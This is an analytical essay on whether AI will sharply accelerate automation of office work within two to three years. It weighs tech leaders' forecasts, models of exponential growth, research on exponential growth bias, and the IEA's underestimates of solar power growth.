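# Is a sharp acceleration of cognitive automation within two to three years a reasonable forecast?

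## What the forecast says and how to make it testable

Cognitive automation means AI doing mental work in place of people, mostly work done at a computer, such as drafting contracts, reconciling accounts and writing software. Computers took over parts of this work long ago, such as adding up columns of figures, but until recently people had to do nearly everything that required language or judgment. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do some of that work. Their makers increasingly sell them as agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

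Several leaders and co-founders of large technology companies expect AI systems to take over much of office work, or to seriously damage the job market, within two or three years. Others doubt it, including some who work for the same companies. To judge the forecast, we need to know what would count as it coming true, and public statements differ on this more than the headlines suggest.

### Who forecast what

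Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, made the boldest forecast. In an interview published by the Financial Times on 11 February 2026, he said he expected AI to reach "human-level performance on most, if not all professional tasks". Futurism quotes him as saying that most tasks done by people who work at a computer, such as lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff, "will be fully automated by an AI within the next 12 to 18 months". The 18 months end in August 2027, and more than half of that time has passed by early December 2026.

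Suleyman's February forecast was about tasks, but Fortune (2026) made it about jobs, writing that law and business graduates had 18 months until they were "out of luck". He objected to that reading on 8 June on *Decoder*, a podcast from The Verge. Automating parts of the work "does not necessarily mean that the role goes away at all", he said in a passage quoted in The Verge's *Microsoft AI chief walks back comments about AI taking over white-collar work* (2026). The distinction is fair, and his February sentence supports it. But he also weakened his claim about tasks. In June he said that things like sending an email and putting together a slide deck were "increasingly" becoming automated, and the quoted passage gives no date. In February he had predicted that most of a lawyer's tasks would be fully automated by the summer of 2027.

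Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), an interview of 28 May 2025, he said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, which means between May 2026 and May 2030. This is the reporters' paraphrase. The interview also quotes Amodei giving a shorter deadline, "as little as a couple of years or less", but he was talking about how soon companies will move from AI that helps an employee to AI that does the job. People who retell the forecast tend to lose such details. For example, Mousicos (2026), in *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative*, says Amodei predicted the possible loss of all white-collar jobs.

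His position has changed since then. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a more alarming essay in January 2026, a milder account in May in which automation multiplies what each worker produces, and a suggestion in June that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, made the forecast closest to "two or three years". He told *Decoder* on 22 October 2026 that AI could significantly harm the job market within that time, according to EconoTimes' *Bill Gates Says AI Could Harm Jobs Within Two to Three Years* (2026). El Cronista's *Bill Gates, Microsoft cofounder* (2026) gives the same period and adds harm to digital security. Both articles paraphrase him. He named telesales, telephone support and accounting as work that AI could do more cheaply,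 but did not estimate how many jobs would be lost.

In an essay of 26 August 2026, Gates also predicted that AI would take about a decade to reach jobs in law, medicine, customer service, software and manufacturing, and in the October interview he spoke of a transition of roughly 20 years. These timelines are consistent with his shorter one, since harm can start in two years while the larger change may take ten or twenty. But they give little support to the view that AI will do most office work by 2029. He was more tentative in 2025, when Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that people in the field disagreed about whether AI would take over the most complex coding "within the next year or two" or in about ten years.

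Suleyman said "will", so his forecast can be shown to be wrong in August 2027. Amodei and Gates, at least in paraphrase, said "could". Even if unemployment stays near 4% until 2030, someone can still say it could have risen, so this kind of forecast is testable only with a probability attached.

Suleyman and Amodei also sell the product whose power they predict. That is a good reason to want independent evidence, but it doesn't refute the forecast. Amodei is aware of the charge of hype, and in the same interview he suggested a tax of perhaps 3% on the revenue that AI companies earn from the use of their models, which would be an odd proposal if he were only making a sales pitch.

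### Three claims inside one forecast

These statements conflate three predictions: what AI will be able to do, what companies will have it do, and how jobs and output will change as a result. Each can come true without the next. None of the three men gave a threshold precise enough to test, so the thresholds below involve some judgment. Two to three years from early December 2026 is the end of 2028 to the end of 2029. Gates's window is almost exactly the same, Suleyman's closes well before that period begins, and Amodei's closes a few months after it ends.

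Claim A, about capability, is that AI can do most computer-based tasks to a professional standard. This could be tested by giving AI a broad sample of paid projects from many occupations, with the same instructions a professional would get. Claim A is true if, by the end of 2028, expert judges rate the results of AI working alone as at least as good as the professional's on projects that make up more than half of the working hours in the sample. If AI first reaches that threshold in 2029, only the three-year version of the claim is true. The test weights projects by hours because Suleyman's "most tasks" could mean most tasks by number or most of the working time, and these can differ widely. Suppose a lawyer answers twenty emails in an hour and then spends six hours on a legal brief. An AI that can write the emails but not the brief can do 95% of her tasks, but those tasks take up only 14%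 of her working time.

Claim B, which is about use, is that firms will hand a large share of such tasks to AI. A fair threshold is that by the end of 2029, AI does a quarter of the computer-based work that office employees across the economy were doing at the end of 2026, measured by the hours they spent on it. People may still assign the work and check the result. A quarter is lenient, since Suleyman's "most" would require more than half, but it is far beyond the ordinary use of a chatbot as an assistant. In May 2025, people were using AI mainly for help with a job, according to Axios's summary of Anthropic's research. Amodei forecast that this would shift towards AI doing the job itself in a "couple of years or less".

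Claim C is about visible changes in employment or output. Two tests seem reasonable, and passing either by the end of 2029 would be enough. The first is that US employment in the occupations most exposed to AI falls at least 10% relative to the least exposed ones, counting from the end of 2026. This test compares occupations because a recession can also destroy office jobs. The second is that US output per hour worked grows for two years running at twice its average rate of the previous two decades. Both tests are much easier to pass than Amodei's numbers. US unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, so it would have to more than double to reach even the bottom of his range.

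Much of the popular argument gets from A to C by assuming that the steps between are short. Axios says outright that companies will switch from people to machines as soon as the technology works as well as a person. Gates expects something similar because a firm that automates can cut its costs, and its rivals then feel they have to follow.

There are at least two ways for the chain to break. A company may not hand over work that AI could do, because the mistakes are expensive or because somebody has to answer for the result. Or it may hand over a great deal and keep its staff. Amodei himself described the second possibility in May 2026, with a version of the Jevons paradox (when a resource becomes cheaper to use, people may use so much more of it that total consumption rises). If AI takes over 90% of a job, the employee can spread the remaining 10% over the whole week and produce ten times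 as much. Whether she keeps the job depends on demand, because

jobs = total output demanded / output per worker.

Employment stays the same if customers want ten times as much, but falls by 70% if they want only three times as much. Claim B is true in both cases. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, made a related point when he told graduates that "the task and the purpose of a job are not the same", as quoted by Search Engine Journal.

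Employment can also fall before AI takes over any work, because a firm that expects AI to do a job next year may decline to fill it now. Axios reported in 2025 that chief executives were privately discussing such hiring pauses, and that before filling a job, its own managers had to explain why AI would not be doing it.

People in the AI industry disagree about claim C. Lichtenberg reports that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that he did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher a year later. In May of that year, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, admitted that he had expected a larger effect on entry-level office jobs by then. Mousicos quotes him as saying that his "intuitions were just off". Neither remark is much evidence about claim A, because someone can be right about what the machines will be able to do and badly wrong about how soon that will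 affect employment figures.

### What "reasonable" can mean

In the strictest sense, a forecast is reasonable if it describes the most likely outcome. For a yes-or-no claim such as A, B or C, this means a probability above 50%.

In a looser sense, a forecast is reasonable if a calibrated forecaster could hold it at some stated probability. A forecaster is calibrated if the things she calls 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. Two calibrated forecasters with different information might give claim B probabilities of 15% and 40% without either making a mistake. Someone who gives it 98%, or one in a thousand, would need a very good argument.

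In the loosest sense, a forecast is reasonable if the chance of its coming true is large enough to prepare for, which depends on costs as well as probabilities. A retraining programme that costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of harm if claim C came true pays for itself, on average, if the probability of C is above 5%. Amodei's question to the sceptics in the 2025 interview, "Well, what if they're right?", is an argument of this type. It may be a good reason to prepare, but it isn't a reason to think mass unemployment is likely, and replying that mass unemployment probably won't happen doesn't rebut it. In much of the public dispute, one side is arguing about whether to prepare and the other about whether mass unemployment is likely.

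The three claims will usually deserve different probabilities. If, for illustration, A has a 60% chance, B has a 40% chance given A, and C has a 50% chance given both, then the chance of all three is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 12%. The overall chance of C is somewhat higher, because C can also come true without one of the earlier steps, as with the hiring pauses. Someone with these estimates thinks the capability forecast is more likely than not to be right and mass effects on jobs by 2029 are fairly unlikely, but still has ample reason to prepare.

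To estimate a probability, forecasters commonly start with a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in a set of comparable past cases (the reference class). If 12 of 60 comparable forecasts came true on time, the starting estimate is 20%, and forecasters then adjust it up or down for the particulars of the case.

The base rate depends on which past cases count as comparable. Gates's own historical examples suggest a low one, since the move from farms to offices took generations and personal computers took about 20 years to change working habits much. He thinks AI belongs in a different class because earlier machines replaced particular kinds of labour and left human thinking scarce, whereas AI, he writes, "can replace and even exceed human cognition" (quoted in Redmond Channel Partner, 2026). That difference bears mostly on claim C, since it suggests that displaced workers will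 have fewer other jobs to move into. AI also runs on devices that people already own and takes instructions in ordinary language. These are reasons to expect faster use, so they bear on claim B. The older cases are still relevant, but the choice of reference class needs to be justified.

### Steady growth and acceleration

"Sharp acceleration" sounds like a single idea and covers at least two. A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every equal stretch of time. Its value at time t is

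x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/T)

where x₀ is the value at the start and T is the doubling time, the time in which the quantity doubles. The same curve can be written as x₀ · e^(gt), with a constant growth rate g = ln 2 / T, or about 0.69/T.

Logistic growth looks the same at first and then levels off:

x(t) = K / (1 + e^(−g(t − m)))

Here K is the ceiling and m is the midpoint, the time when x reaches half of K. The growth rate at any moment is g(1 − x/K). When x is at 1% of the ceiling, the curve still grows at 99% of the pure exponential rate. That difference is too small to detect in almost any real data, so early measurements give little information about where the ceiling is. By the midpoint, the growth rate has fallen to half the exponential rate.

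In faster-than-exponential growth, the growth rate rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. A standard example is the hyperbola x(t) = c / (s − t), where c is a constant and each doubling takes half as long as the previous one. The formula becomes infinite at time s, which no real quantity does, but a real quantity could follow such a curve for a while. The usual reason for expecting such growth in AI is that AI may speed up the research that produces better AI.

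Acceleration in the strict sense is a rise in the percentage growth rate. It shows up on a logarithmic chart, where equal distances represent equal multiples. Steady exponential growth is a straight line, acceleration bends the line upward, and an approaching ceiling bends it downward.

On a linear chart, steady exponential growth can look like a sudden acceleration. Something that starts at 1 and doubles every seven months reaches 3.3 after one year, 10.8 after two and 35 after three. More than 70% of the rise falls in the third year, so the chart seems to show a take-off after two slow years, although the growth rate has not changed. Where the take-off appears depends on where the chart ends. If the chart includes a fourth year, in which the value reaches 116, the third year looks like part of the flat stretch. On a chart that ends at the present day, the take-off therefore seems to be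 starting about now.

A change in the doubling time is another matter. Seven months and four months are the figures that come up most in arguments about the trend in AI, and the gap between them compounds quickly:

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 11 times | 35 times |
| 4 months | 8 times | 64 times | 512 times |

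Two forecasts that differ only in doubling time will be about six times apart after two years and more than fourteen times apart after three. Moving from the first row to the second is an acceleration, but staying in the second row for three years is not, because the doubling time stays the same even though the total growth is large.

Claims A and B are about shares of work, and a share that starts at 5% cannot grow 64 times. Suppose, for illustration, that office tasks range from one minute to a thousand hours, and that each doubling of length covers the same share of working hours. That range contains about 16 doublings, so each time the longest task that AI can handle doubles, another 6% or so of the work comes within reach. Three years of seven-month doublings would add about 32 percentage points, and three years of four-month doublings would add about 57. In both cases the share would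 rise in a nearly straight line, even though the length of tasks AI can handle would be growing exponentially.

Real work is surely less evenly distributed than this. If half of it consisted of tasks that take one to four days, AI would move through that range in two doublings, which would take 14 months at the slower pace and eight at the faster one. Costs can have a similar effect if AI becomes cheaper than an employee for many tasks in the same year. So a sharp change in claim B or C doesn't require the underlying technology to accelerate, nor would such an acceleration guarantee a sharp change at work.

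Those who expect rapid automation often say that doubters are repeating an old mistake by failing to grasp exponential growth in its early phase. If they are right, this is a reason to expect large changes if the current trend continues, but not a reason to think the trend is about to steepen.

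## Why people misjudge exponential growth

The complaint that doubters don't grasp exponential growth is based on a real finding. Since the 1970s, psychologists have shown people quantities that grow at a compound rate and asked them to estimate later values. Most people answer far too low, often because they treat the growth as nearly linear. This tendency is called exponential growth bias. The evidence for it is good, although the experiment that made it famous is one of the weaker ones. It is much less clear that the bias explains why people disagree about AI.

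### The pollution experiment

Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published that experiment in 1975. They showed psychology students at Penn State University an index of air pollution for the years 1970 to 1974: 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148. Some students had to predict the index for 1979 by intuition, and others had to say when it would reach 25,000 if nobody intervened. The series follows e^t, rounded to whole numbers, where t is the number of years since 1969. The index therefore multiplies by about 2.7 every year and reaches roughly 22,000 in 1979.

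Most students guessed far too low. *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* (Teichman and Zamir, 2022) reports that in some versions of the task, 90% of the students answered below half the correct value, and two-thirds answered below a tenth of it, which for the series above is about 2,200. Students did no better when they saw the series as a curve, or when they had to estimate the value for every year up to 1979 instead of only the last one.

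Wagenaar and Sagaria thought that people do understand that growth compounds, but use too small an exponent. If a quantity starts at k and grows at rate r per year, its true value after t years is k·(1+r)^t. The value that a person perceives is

b(t) = a·k·(1+r)^(c·t)

Here c measures how much of the growth the person perceives, and is at most 1. The multiplier a, which is at least 1, represents a general upward correction, as when someone senses that the answer must be large and raises her estimate, usually by too little. An unbiased person has a = 1 and c = 1.

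In a follow-up study, *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), Timmers and Wagenaar put c at about 0.20 for most people who see numbers and at about 0.04 for those who see a graph. The last value of the pollution series is 148, so the correct value five years later is 148 × 2.718^5, or about 22,000. If we leave out the upward correction by setting a to 1, a person with c = 0.20 shrinks the exponent from 5 to 1 and expects 148 × 2.718, or about 400, which is the value the series really reaches after one year. With c = 0.04, she expects only about 180.

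However, the experiment is "seriously flawed", as Hamann (2022) argues in *On getting it right by being wrong*, which warns against carrying such errors forward for decades. For example, the numbers the students saw were not exactly exponential, since they grew by factors of 2.3, 2.9, 2.75 and 2.7 from year to year. This probably matters little, because even a student who used the lowest factor would have predicted about 10,200 for 1979, which is just under half the correct value but far above a tenth of it.

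A bigger problem is the choice of air pollution as the subject, since it doesn't have to grow exponentially. A student could understand compound growth and still give a low answer because she expected the rise in pollution to slow down, which might be a sensible forecast. Finally, the article gives no details of the other series the students saw, so readers can't check how much the results depend on the particular numbers. Later researchers, including critics, have kept returning to the one published example.

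Teichman and Zamir accept the criticism but think the later research still holds without the 1975 study. This seems right, because in many of the later experiments participants answer questions about compound interest at a stated rate, so they have no reason to wonder whether the growth will continue.

### What people do instead of compounding

*Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* (Levy and Tasoff, 2016) is one of the strongest of these later studies. Levy and Tasoff asked a representative sample of Americans ten questions about the value of financial assets and paid them for accurate answers. People took part online, so they could use a calculator or ask a friend. Levy and Tasoff then estimated a score for each person, where 1 means compounding correctly and 0 means ignoring compounding and adding the same amount of interest every year. About a third of the sample scored 0,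 the median score was 0.6, and 96% scored below 1.

In their model, a person with score α believes that one dollar invested for T years at interest rate i will grow to

(1 + αi)^T + (1 − α)·i·T

A $100 investment at 10% annual interest grows to $1,745 in 30 years. Someone who ignores compounding expects $400. Someone with the median score of 0.6, on a scale from 0 (ignores compounding) to 1 (accounts for it fully), expects about $694, which is 60% too low.

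Levy and Tasoff had good reason not to use the older model. It implies that people misjudge growth even over a single period, before any interest has compounded, but three-quarters of their sample got such questions exactly right. Other researchers, including Jones (1984) in *Perception of inflation*, have argued that people's estimates instead follow a polynomial, a curve such as a quadratic that steepens more slowly than an exponential.

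There may be no single right model of how people estimate exponential growth. Teichman and Zamir report that when the psychologists Fabian Christandl and Detlef Fetchenhauer asked people to describe their thinking, about a third said they had multiplied the growth rate by the number of periods. Others did the same and then added something for compounding, often too little, and some guessed.

Financial incentives and education don't reliably reduce exponential growth bias. In one experiment that Teichman and Zamir describe, raising the maximum reward for accuracy from $15 to $75 made no difference. Advanced students of economics and business still showed the bias, though less than other students. Levy and Tasoff found no link between the bias and age or education.

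### Ways of showing growth that reduce the error

Some other changes do help. Timmers and Wagenaar showed people shrinking quantities instead of growing ones. Inflation, for example, can be shown as a fall in the litres of petrol a dollar buys instead of a rise in the price level. They gave 21 shrinking series to 35 students in Utrecht, with 30 seconds for each. Some students predicted the value five years on, and others predicted when the series would reach a certain level.

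Among the students who predicted values, the median of c rose from about 0.20 to between 0.54 and 0.65, depending on the size of the starting numbers. About a quarter of them extrapolated almost correctly, but the weakest quarter hardly improved. Timmers and Wagenaar suggest that a shrinking series makes the task easier because most of the change has already happened in the part that people see. A later value of 3 is easy to believe after 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, but a rise from 3 to 22,026 in the reversed series seems much less plausible.

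They also gave 27 students 72 graphs, each with one rising and one falling curve, and asked which curve would reach the edge of the graph sooner. Both curves always reached it at the same time, but in 67% of cases the students chose the one that was steep at first and then flattened. The students seem to have given too little weight to steepening that had yet to happen.

Presenting growth as a decline is not a complete fix, and advice to do so needs some care, because people misjudge shrinking quantities too. Levy and Tasoff found that people underestimate the remaining value of an asset that loses a fixed percentage each year. Someone who subtracts 10% of the original value five times gets 50%, but the correct answer is 59%. In Timmers and Wagenaar's experiment, the error ran the other way, and predictions for a shrinking series tended to be too high. The tasks differed, since Levy and Tasoff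 gave people the rate, while Timmers and Wagenaar left them to find it in the numbers.

More data doesn't necessarily help either. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) found that people estimated growth better from the series 3, 20, 148 than from 3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76, 148, although both covered the same period. With fewer points, each step looks larger.

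The logarithmic chart is the most relevant aid for arguments about AI. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to continue trends in scatterplots by pointing to a place on the graph or giving a number. The trends were linear or exponential, the vertical axis was linear or logarithmic, and the amount of random scatter in the points varied.

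People extended linear trends accurately and with almost no bias, but underestimated exponential trends when the data were noisy. The results fit the idea that people sometimes mistake a noisy exponential for a quadratic curve, which is close to what Jones had proposed. Errors were smaller when the curve was smooth, when the axis was logarithmic, and among people who knew more mathematics. The logarithmic axis probably helps because it turns an exponential trend into a straight line, which people extend well.

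Logarithmic charts can mislead too. *The exponential growth bias in graphs*, an experiment with students of the humanities and of the formal sciences, confirmed that both linear and logarithmic axes can strongly distort how people read a graph when the axis doesn't suit the context. On a logarithmic axis, a rise from 100 to 200 takes up as much space as a rise from 100,000 to 200,000. This suits comparisons of growth rates but not decisions that depend on absolute numbers, such as how many hospital beds to order.

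### Whether people notice their own error

If people knew how poor their intuition about exponential growth was, they could calculate instead. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Cordes, Foltice and Langer, 2019) tested whether people know this, using 76 second-year business students in Germany who had studied compound interest in their first year. The students answered 14 questions about household finance without a calculator and estimated the chance that each answer was within 10% of the correct one. Their average estimate was 37%, but only 8% of the answers were that close.

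The students then answered the same questions with a calculator, and 75% of the answers were within 10% of the correct value, so most of the earlier error came from arithmetic. The calculator helped much less on the hardest questions, which combined several growth processes of different lengths, such as a savings plan with a payment every year. It raised the share of good answers on these only from 2% to 10%, because most students didn't know the right formula. They still thought they had a 59% chance of being right. They also offered an average of €8.65 to use a calculator on these questions, although it raised their earnings by only €1.62.

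Another study that Teichman and Zamir mention found no benefit from a calculator. The two results are compatible if a calculator helps only people who know what to calculate.

### Estimates during the early Covid-19 epidemic

*Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) reports an online experiment from 25 and 26 March 2020, during the first wave of Covid-19, when exponential growth was in the news every day. The participants were 227 students at Swiss universities, none of them in science, engineering or mathematics. They read about a country with 974 cases of an infectious disease and estimated the number after 30 days. One group saw the growth expressed as a daily rate, and the other saw the same growth, apart from rounding, expressed as a doubling time. Both groups also estimated how many cases the country would avoid by slowing the spread from a faster rate to a slower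 one.

| Question | Correct answer | Median answer from growth rate | Median answer from doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases at 9% a day (doubling every 8 days) | 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Cases at 26% a day (doubling every 3 days) | 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Cases avoided by slowing the spread | 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |

Showing students a doubling time instead of a percentage helped a lot. At the faster rate, 67% of those who saw a doubling time answered too low, compared with 90% of those who saw a percentage. Doubling is easier to do in one's head, since ten doublings multiply a number by about a thousand, while few people can raise 1.26 to the 30th power.

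Both groups badly underestimated how much difference a lower growth rate would make. The same error would lead people to think a four-month doubling time for AI differs little from a seven-month one.

When Schonger and Sele asked these students how others would do, 83% of those who saw growth rates and 91% of those who saw doubling times expected most people's answers to be too low. So someone can warn that others underestimate exponential growth and still underestimate it herself.

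In one study from *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) asked Americans to estimate the number of US coronavirus cases for each day from 17 to 23 March. Some participants, chosen at random, first read a short note explaining that many people wrongly imagine a steady increase, while the number of patients was in fact doubling every three days. At that pace, cases quadruple in six days. The note changed people's estimates (p = 0.003), mainly in how they curved over the week.

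A few sentences can therefore reduce the bias, and correcting the error also increased support for social distancing. But people learned from the note what kind of growth they were dealing with, so the experiment doesn't show that they could have recognised it themselves or judged how long it would last.

### Whether the bias explains doubts about AI

If the length of tasks that AI can handle doubles every seven months, it grows about 35-fold in three years. Someone who perceives only a fifth of the doublings, as in the pollution example, notices about one of the five and expects tasks to become only twice as long. Such a person will be repeatedly surprised and may well mistake steady growth for acceleration.

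This explanation of public surprise is plausible but incomplete. In the experiments, people saw a series of numbers or knew the growth rate. But most people have never seen a chart of AI progress and judge AI by the chatbots they have tried and the news they read. Their forecasts may be too low simply because they lack information.

The bias explains disagreement among specialists much less well. People who study AI trends commonly plot them on a logarithmic axis and fit a straight line, the same aid that reduced the error in the experiment by Ciccione and colleagues. They calculate the next value instead of guessing it. They also see new results several times a year, and such feedback helps. In one experiment that Teichman and Zamir describe, people predicted the next item of a growing series 100 times, saw the correct answer after each attempt, and became very accurate.

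If two specialists look at the same trend line and only one expects AI to do most office work by 2029, they probably disagree about whether the trend will continue or what it means for real work. Neither is likely to have miscalculated the growth. Bad arithmetic is also an unlikely explanation for why the institutions that forecast solar power underestimated its growth for years, since their staff could certainly do the calculations.

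Specialists can misjudge exponential growth too. They can extend a trend line correctly and then rely on intuition to decide what AI that handles tasks 35 times as long would mean for a law firm. Forecasts about jobs also combine several processes, such as falling costs, improving models and gradual adoption. The German students did worst and were most overconfident on questions that combined several growth processes. But such mistakes could make a forecast too high as easily as too low.

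One can check whether a doubter has the bias by giving her the doubling time and asking what the trend implies for three years from now. If she correctly answers that it implies a 35-fold increase but still doesn't expect one, she doubts that the trend will last. Changing her mind would take evidence about AI, which experiments on compound interest don't provide.

The Swiss experiment illustrates the difference. The correct answer for the faster epidemic was a million cases after 30 days, but if the doubling had continued for ten more days, cases would have exceeded the population of Switzerland. Schonger and Sele note that such growth usually has a limit, so a logistic curve may be the better model in the long run. A student who correctly answered a million would have been badly wrong to assume that cases would keep doubling at that rate all spring.

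Expecting trends to weaken may be a reasonable habit. People often underestimate later values when they forecast from a series, and Harvey and Reimers (2012), in *Trend Damping*, consider whether this might be an adaptation to the natural environment. If most trends people meet flatten out, a forecaster who allows for this will often be right but will do badly in an experiment where growth never stops.

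Exponential growth bias can also make people too confident that growth will continue. In a 1979 experiment, Wagenaar and Timmers showed people a square pond on a screen filling with duckweed and asked how long the weed would take to cover it. They underestimated the growth, so they expected the weed to run out of room later than it did.

Teichman and Zamir think the same error helps explain why people join pyramid schemes, in which members earn money by recruiting new members. If every member has to recruit six others, the thirteenth round needs 13 billion people, more than there are on Earth. Those who join are enthusiastic because they misjudge exponential growth and fail to see how quickly the recruits will run out.

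## Growth that forecasting institutions underestimated

Solar power is a well-known case of professional forecasters missing exponential growth. The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes projections that reach decades ahead in its annual *World Energy Outlook*, and for most of this century its main projections for solar panels were far too low. The errors came from the IEA's assumptions about policy, costs and limits, and anyone who forecasts AI has to make similar assumptions.

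### The projections and the outcome

The Outlook of 2000 forecast that the world's total solar capacity would be 18 gigawatts (18 billion watts) in 2020, according to Energy Bulletin. Capacity is roughly the power that the panels deliver in full sun. The actual capacity in 2020 was about 770 gigawatts, or 43 times the forecast.

The same article is almost certainly wrong to claim that the world installed about 18 GW in 2007, seven years after this forecast. Annual additions were still below 20 GW in 2010, according to the IEA's *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?*, and figures from the Earth Policy Institute imply a world total of about 41 GW at the end of that year. Subtracting both the 2010 additions and 18 GW for 2007 would leave very little for 2008, 2009 and all the years before 2007. The forecast was still much too low. Subtracting only the 2010 additions leaves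 more than 21 GW at the end of 2009, so the world passed the total projected for 2020 about eleven years early.

Later editions started from better numbers but made much the same mistake. Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, plotted the projections against actual installations and found that every Outlook since 2002 "assumed the sector would hardly grow or even contract", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy's Rapid Growth* (2017). Koomey explains in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* that each year the IEA raised its starting point to the latest figure and then projected nearly constant annual installations. According to ScienceAlert, the IEA expected in early 2016 that the world would add 50 GW a year. The world added 97 GW in 2017.

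The table compares the central scenario of five editions with what happened. The figure for the 2018 edition comes from pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018), and the 2026 figure comes from *Predicting Solar*, an analysis by the pseudonymous blogger Cremieux.

| Edition | Central projection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 18 GW in total by 2020 | About 770 GW |
| 2016 | 481 GW in total by 2020, 949 GW by 2030 | About 770 GW by 2020, about 2,800 GW by the end of 2025 |
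| 2018 | Annual additions falling to 90 GW by 2035 | 138 GW added in 2020, 634 GW in 2025 |
| 2020 | 2,019 GW in total by 2030 | About 2,800 GW by the end of 2025 |
| 2026 | About 600 GW added every year until 2040 | 634 GW added in 2025, about 550 GW expected for 2026 |

Counts of recent solar additions vary somewhat. The IEA first put the 2025 figure at 605 GW, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026), and later raised it to 634 GW. The older projections were too low whichever count is used.

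If annual additions stay constant, total capacity grows linearly, so the IEA's lines look a lot like the answers of people who ignore compounding. Real capacity kept doubling. It rose from about 41 GW at the end of 2010 to about 2,800 GW at the end of 2025, the total given in PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA* (2026), which is six doublings in 15 years. The doubling time was about 2.4 years until 2020 and about 2.7 years after that, so solar did not accelerate in the strict sense. Its fairly steady exponential growth went on for longer than the IEA expected.

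### Why the projections were flat

The main cause was probably how the IEA treated policy. Until 2019, its central projection was the New Policies Scenario, which assumed, as Koomey explains, that governments would keep their current policies and renew those that expired. But governments kept raising their targets. In 2008 China set a target of 1.8 GW of solar by 2020, and by the end of 2016 it had raised that target to 105 GW. A projection based on the first target would have been too low by a factor of almost 60, even if China had only just met the later one.

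Governments subsidised so many solar panels that they helped make them cheaper, and the lower prices helped governments raise their targets. The IEA called this a "virtuous cycle" in China, but its projections held policy fixed and so left out the effect of cheaper panels on government targets.

The IEA's cost assumptions also lagged. Most of a solar plant's cost comes before it sells any electricity, so its total cost depends heavily on the interest rate on its loan. Evans (2021) reports in *'Exceptional new normal'* that the IEA substantially revised the assumed cost of financing wind and solar plants in its 2020 Outlook, which considerably raised its projections for renewables. A solar executive complained more broadly in PES that the IEA was consistently too pessimistic about both the growth and the cost of solar. His industry had an interest in higher projections, but solar's actual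 growth supports that part of his complaint.

Koomey suspects a deeper problem, which has to do with the experience curve. This is the regularity that a product's cost falls by a roughly fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If the cost was c₀ when the world had made x₀ units, the cost after x units is

c(x) = c₀ · (x/x₀)^(−b)

and each doubling lowers the cost by a share of 1 − 2^(−b). For solar panels, Koomey puts that share at 20–25%, which makes b about 0.32 to 0.42.

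The world had about 400 GW of solar at the end of 2017. Under a flat projection of 100 GW added each year for 20 years, the total would have grown to 2,400 GW, six times as much, which is about 2.6 doublings. If each doubling cut the cost of panels by 20%, the cost would have fallen to 0.8^2.6, or 56% of its starting level. At 25% per doubling, it would have fallen to 48%. The projection therefore implied that panels would become about half as expensive without any increase in annual installations, which Koomey reasonably calls a "real inconsistency".

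Falling costs don't necessarily produce exponential growth. If each 1% fall in cost raises annual installations by about ε%, and nothing else affects them, then annual installations grow in proportion to x^(bε), and the total, x, grows exponentially only if bε equals 1. With Koomey's figures, ε would have to be between 2.4 and 3.1, which is a strong response. If buyers respond less strongly than that, the percentage growth rate falls over time, and if they respond more strongly, growth is faster than exponential. This all assumes that the experience curve holds, but statistical tests are needed to show how well such curves predict costs.

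The IEA expected solar costs to keep falling and projected that new solar power in India would become cheaper than coal power by 2025, so critics who conclude that its model had no learning in it go too far. The IEA doubted, however, that low costs would lead to much more building. Koomey suggests that its model may have contained arbitrary limits on how much solar a grid could take. He and his colleagues had found such limits in a model of the US Energy Information Administration, where the limits held back wind power even in scenarios with high carbon taxes. But his suggestion about the IEA's model is a guess, and according to Hoekstra the IEA did not let outsiders see how the model worked.

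### The IEA's reply

The IEA has long answered that its Outlook contains scenarios, not forecasts. A scenario describes what would happen if governments kept to certain policies, so if they change those policies, the outcome can't show that the scenario was wrong. This is logically fair, but it is also convenient for an organisation that described the Outlook as "the world's most authoritative source of energy-market analysis and projections" (quoted in pv magazine USA). In the same article, Hoekstra objects that if policy changes explained the errors, governments must have added large unplanned subsidies every year, which they did not always do.

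The IEA's actual forecasts were also too low, which is stronger evidence against the defence. In one, described in Energi og Klima's *IEA renewables report*, the IEA expected solar to grow by about 40 GW a year and reach 405 GW by 2020, about half the actual total. In May 2021, the IEA raised its forecast for wind and solar growth from six months earlier by more than 25%. Evans quotes the IEA's explanation that more Chinese projects were going ahead without additional subsidies. In that case at least, the IEA had underestimated the market rather than government support.

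The IEA also argued that exponential growth was not the obvious conclusion. After the 2018 Outlook, it pointed out that annual installations had grown by 27% a year for five years. If this continued, they would pass 200 GW in 2020 and 2,100 GW in 2030, which the IEA thought would require construction on an unprecedented scale. The policy goals of the US, the EU, Japan, China and India together required only about 70 GW a year. Low costs might not sustain this growth either, since the cost of onshore wind had kept falling while annual additions fell from 65 GW in 2015 to 44 GW in 2017.

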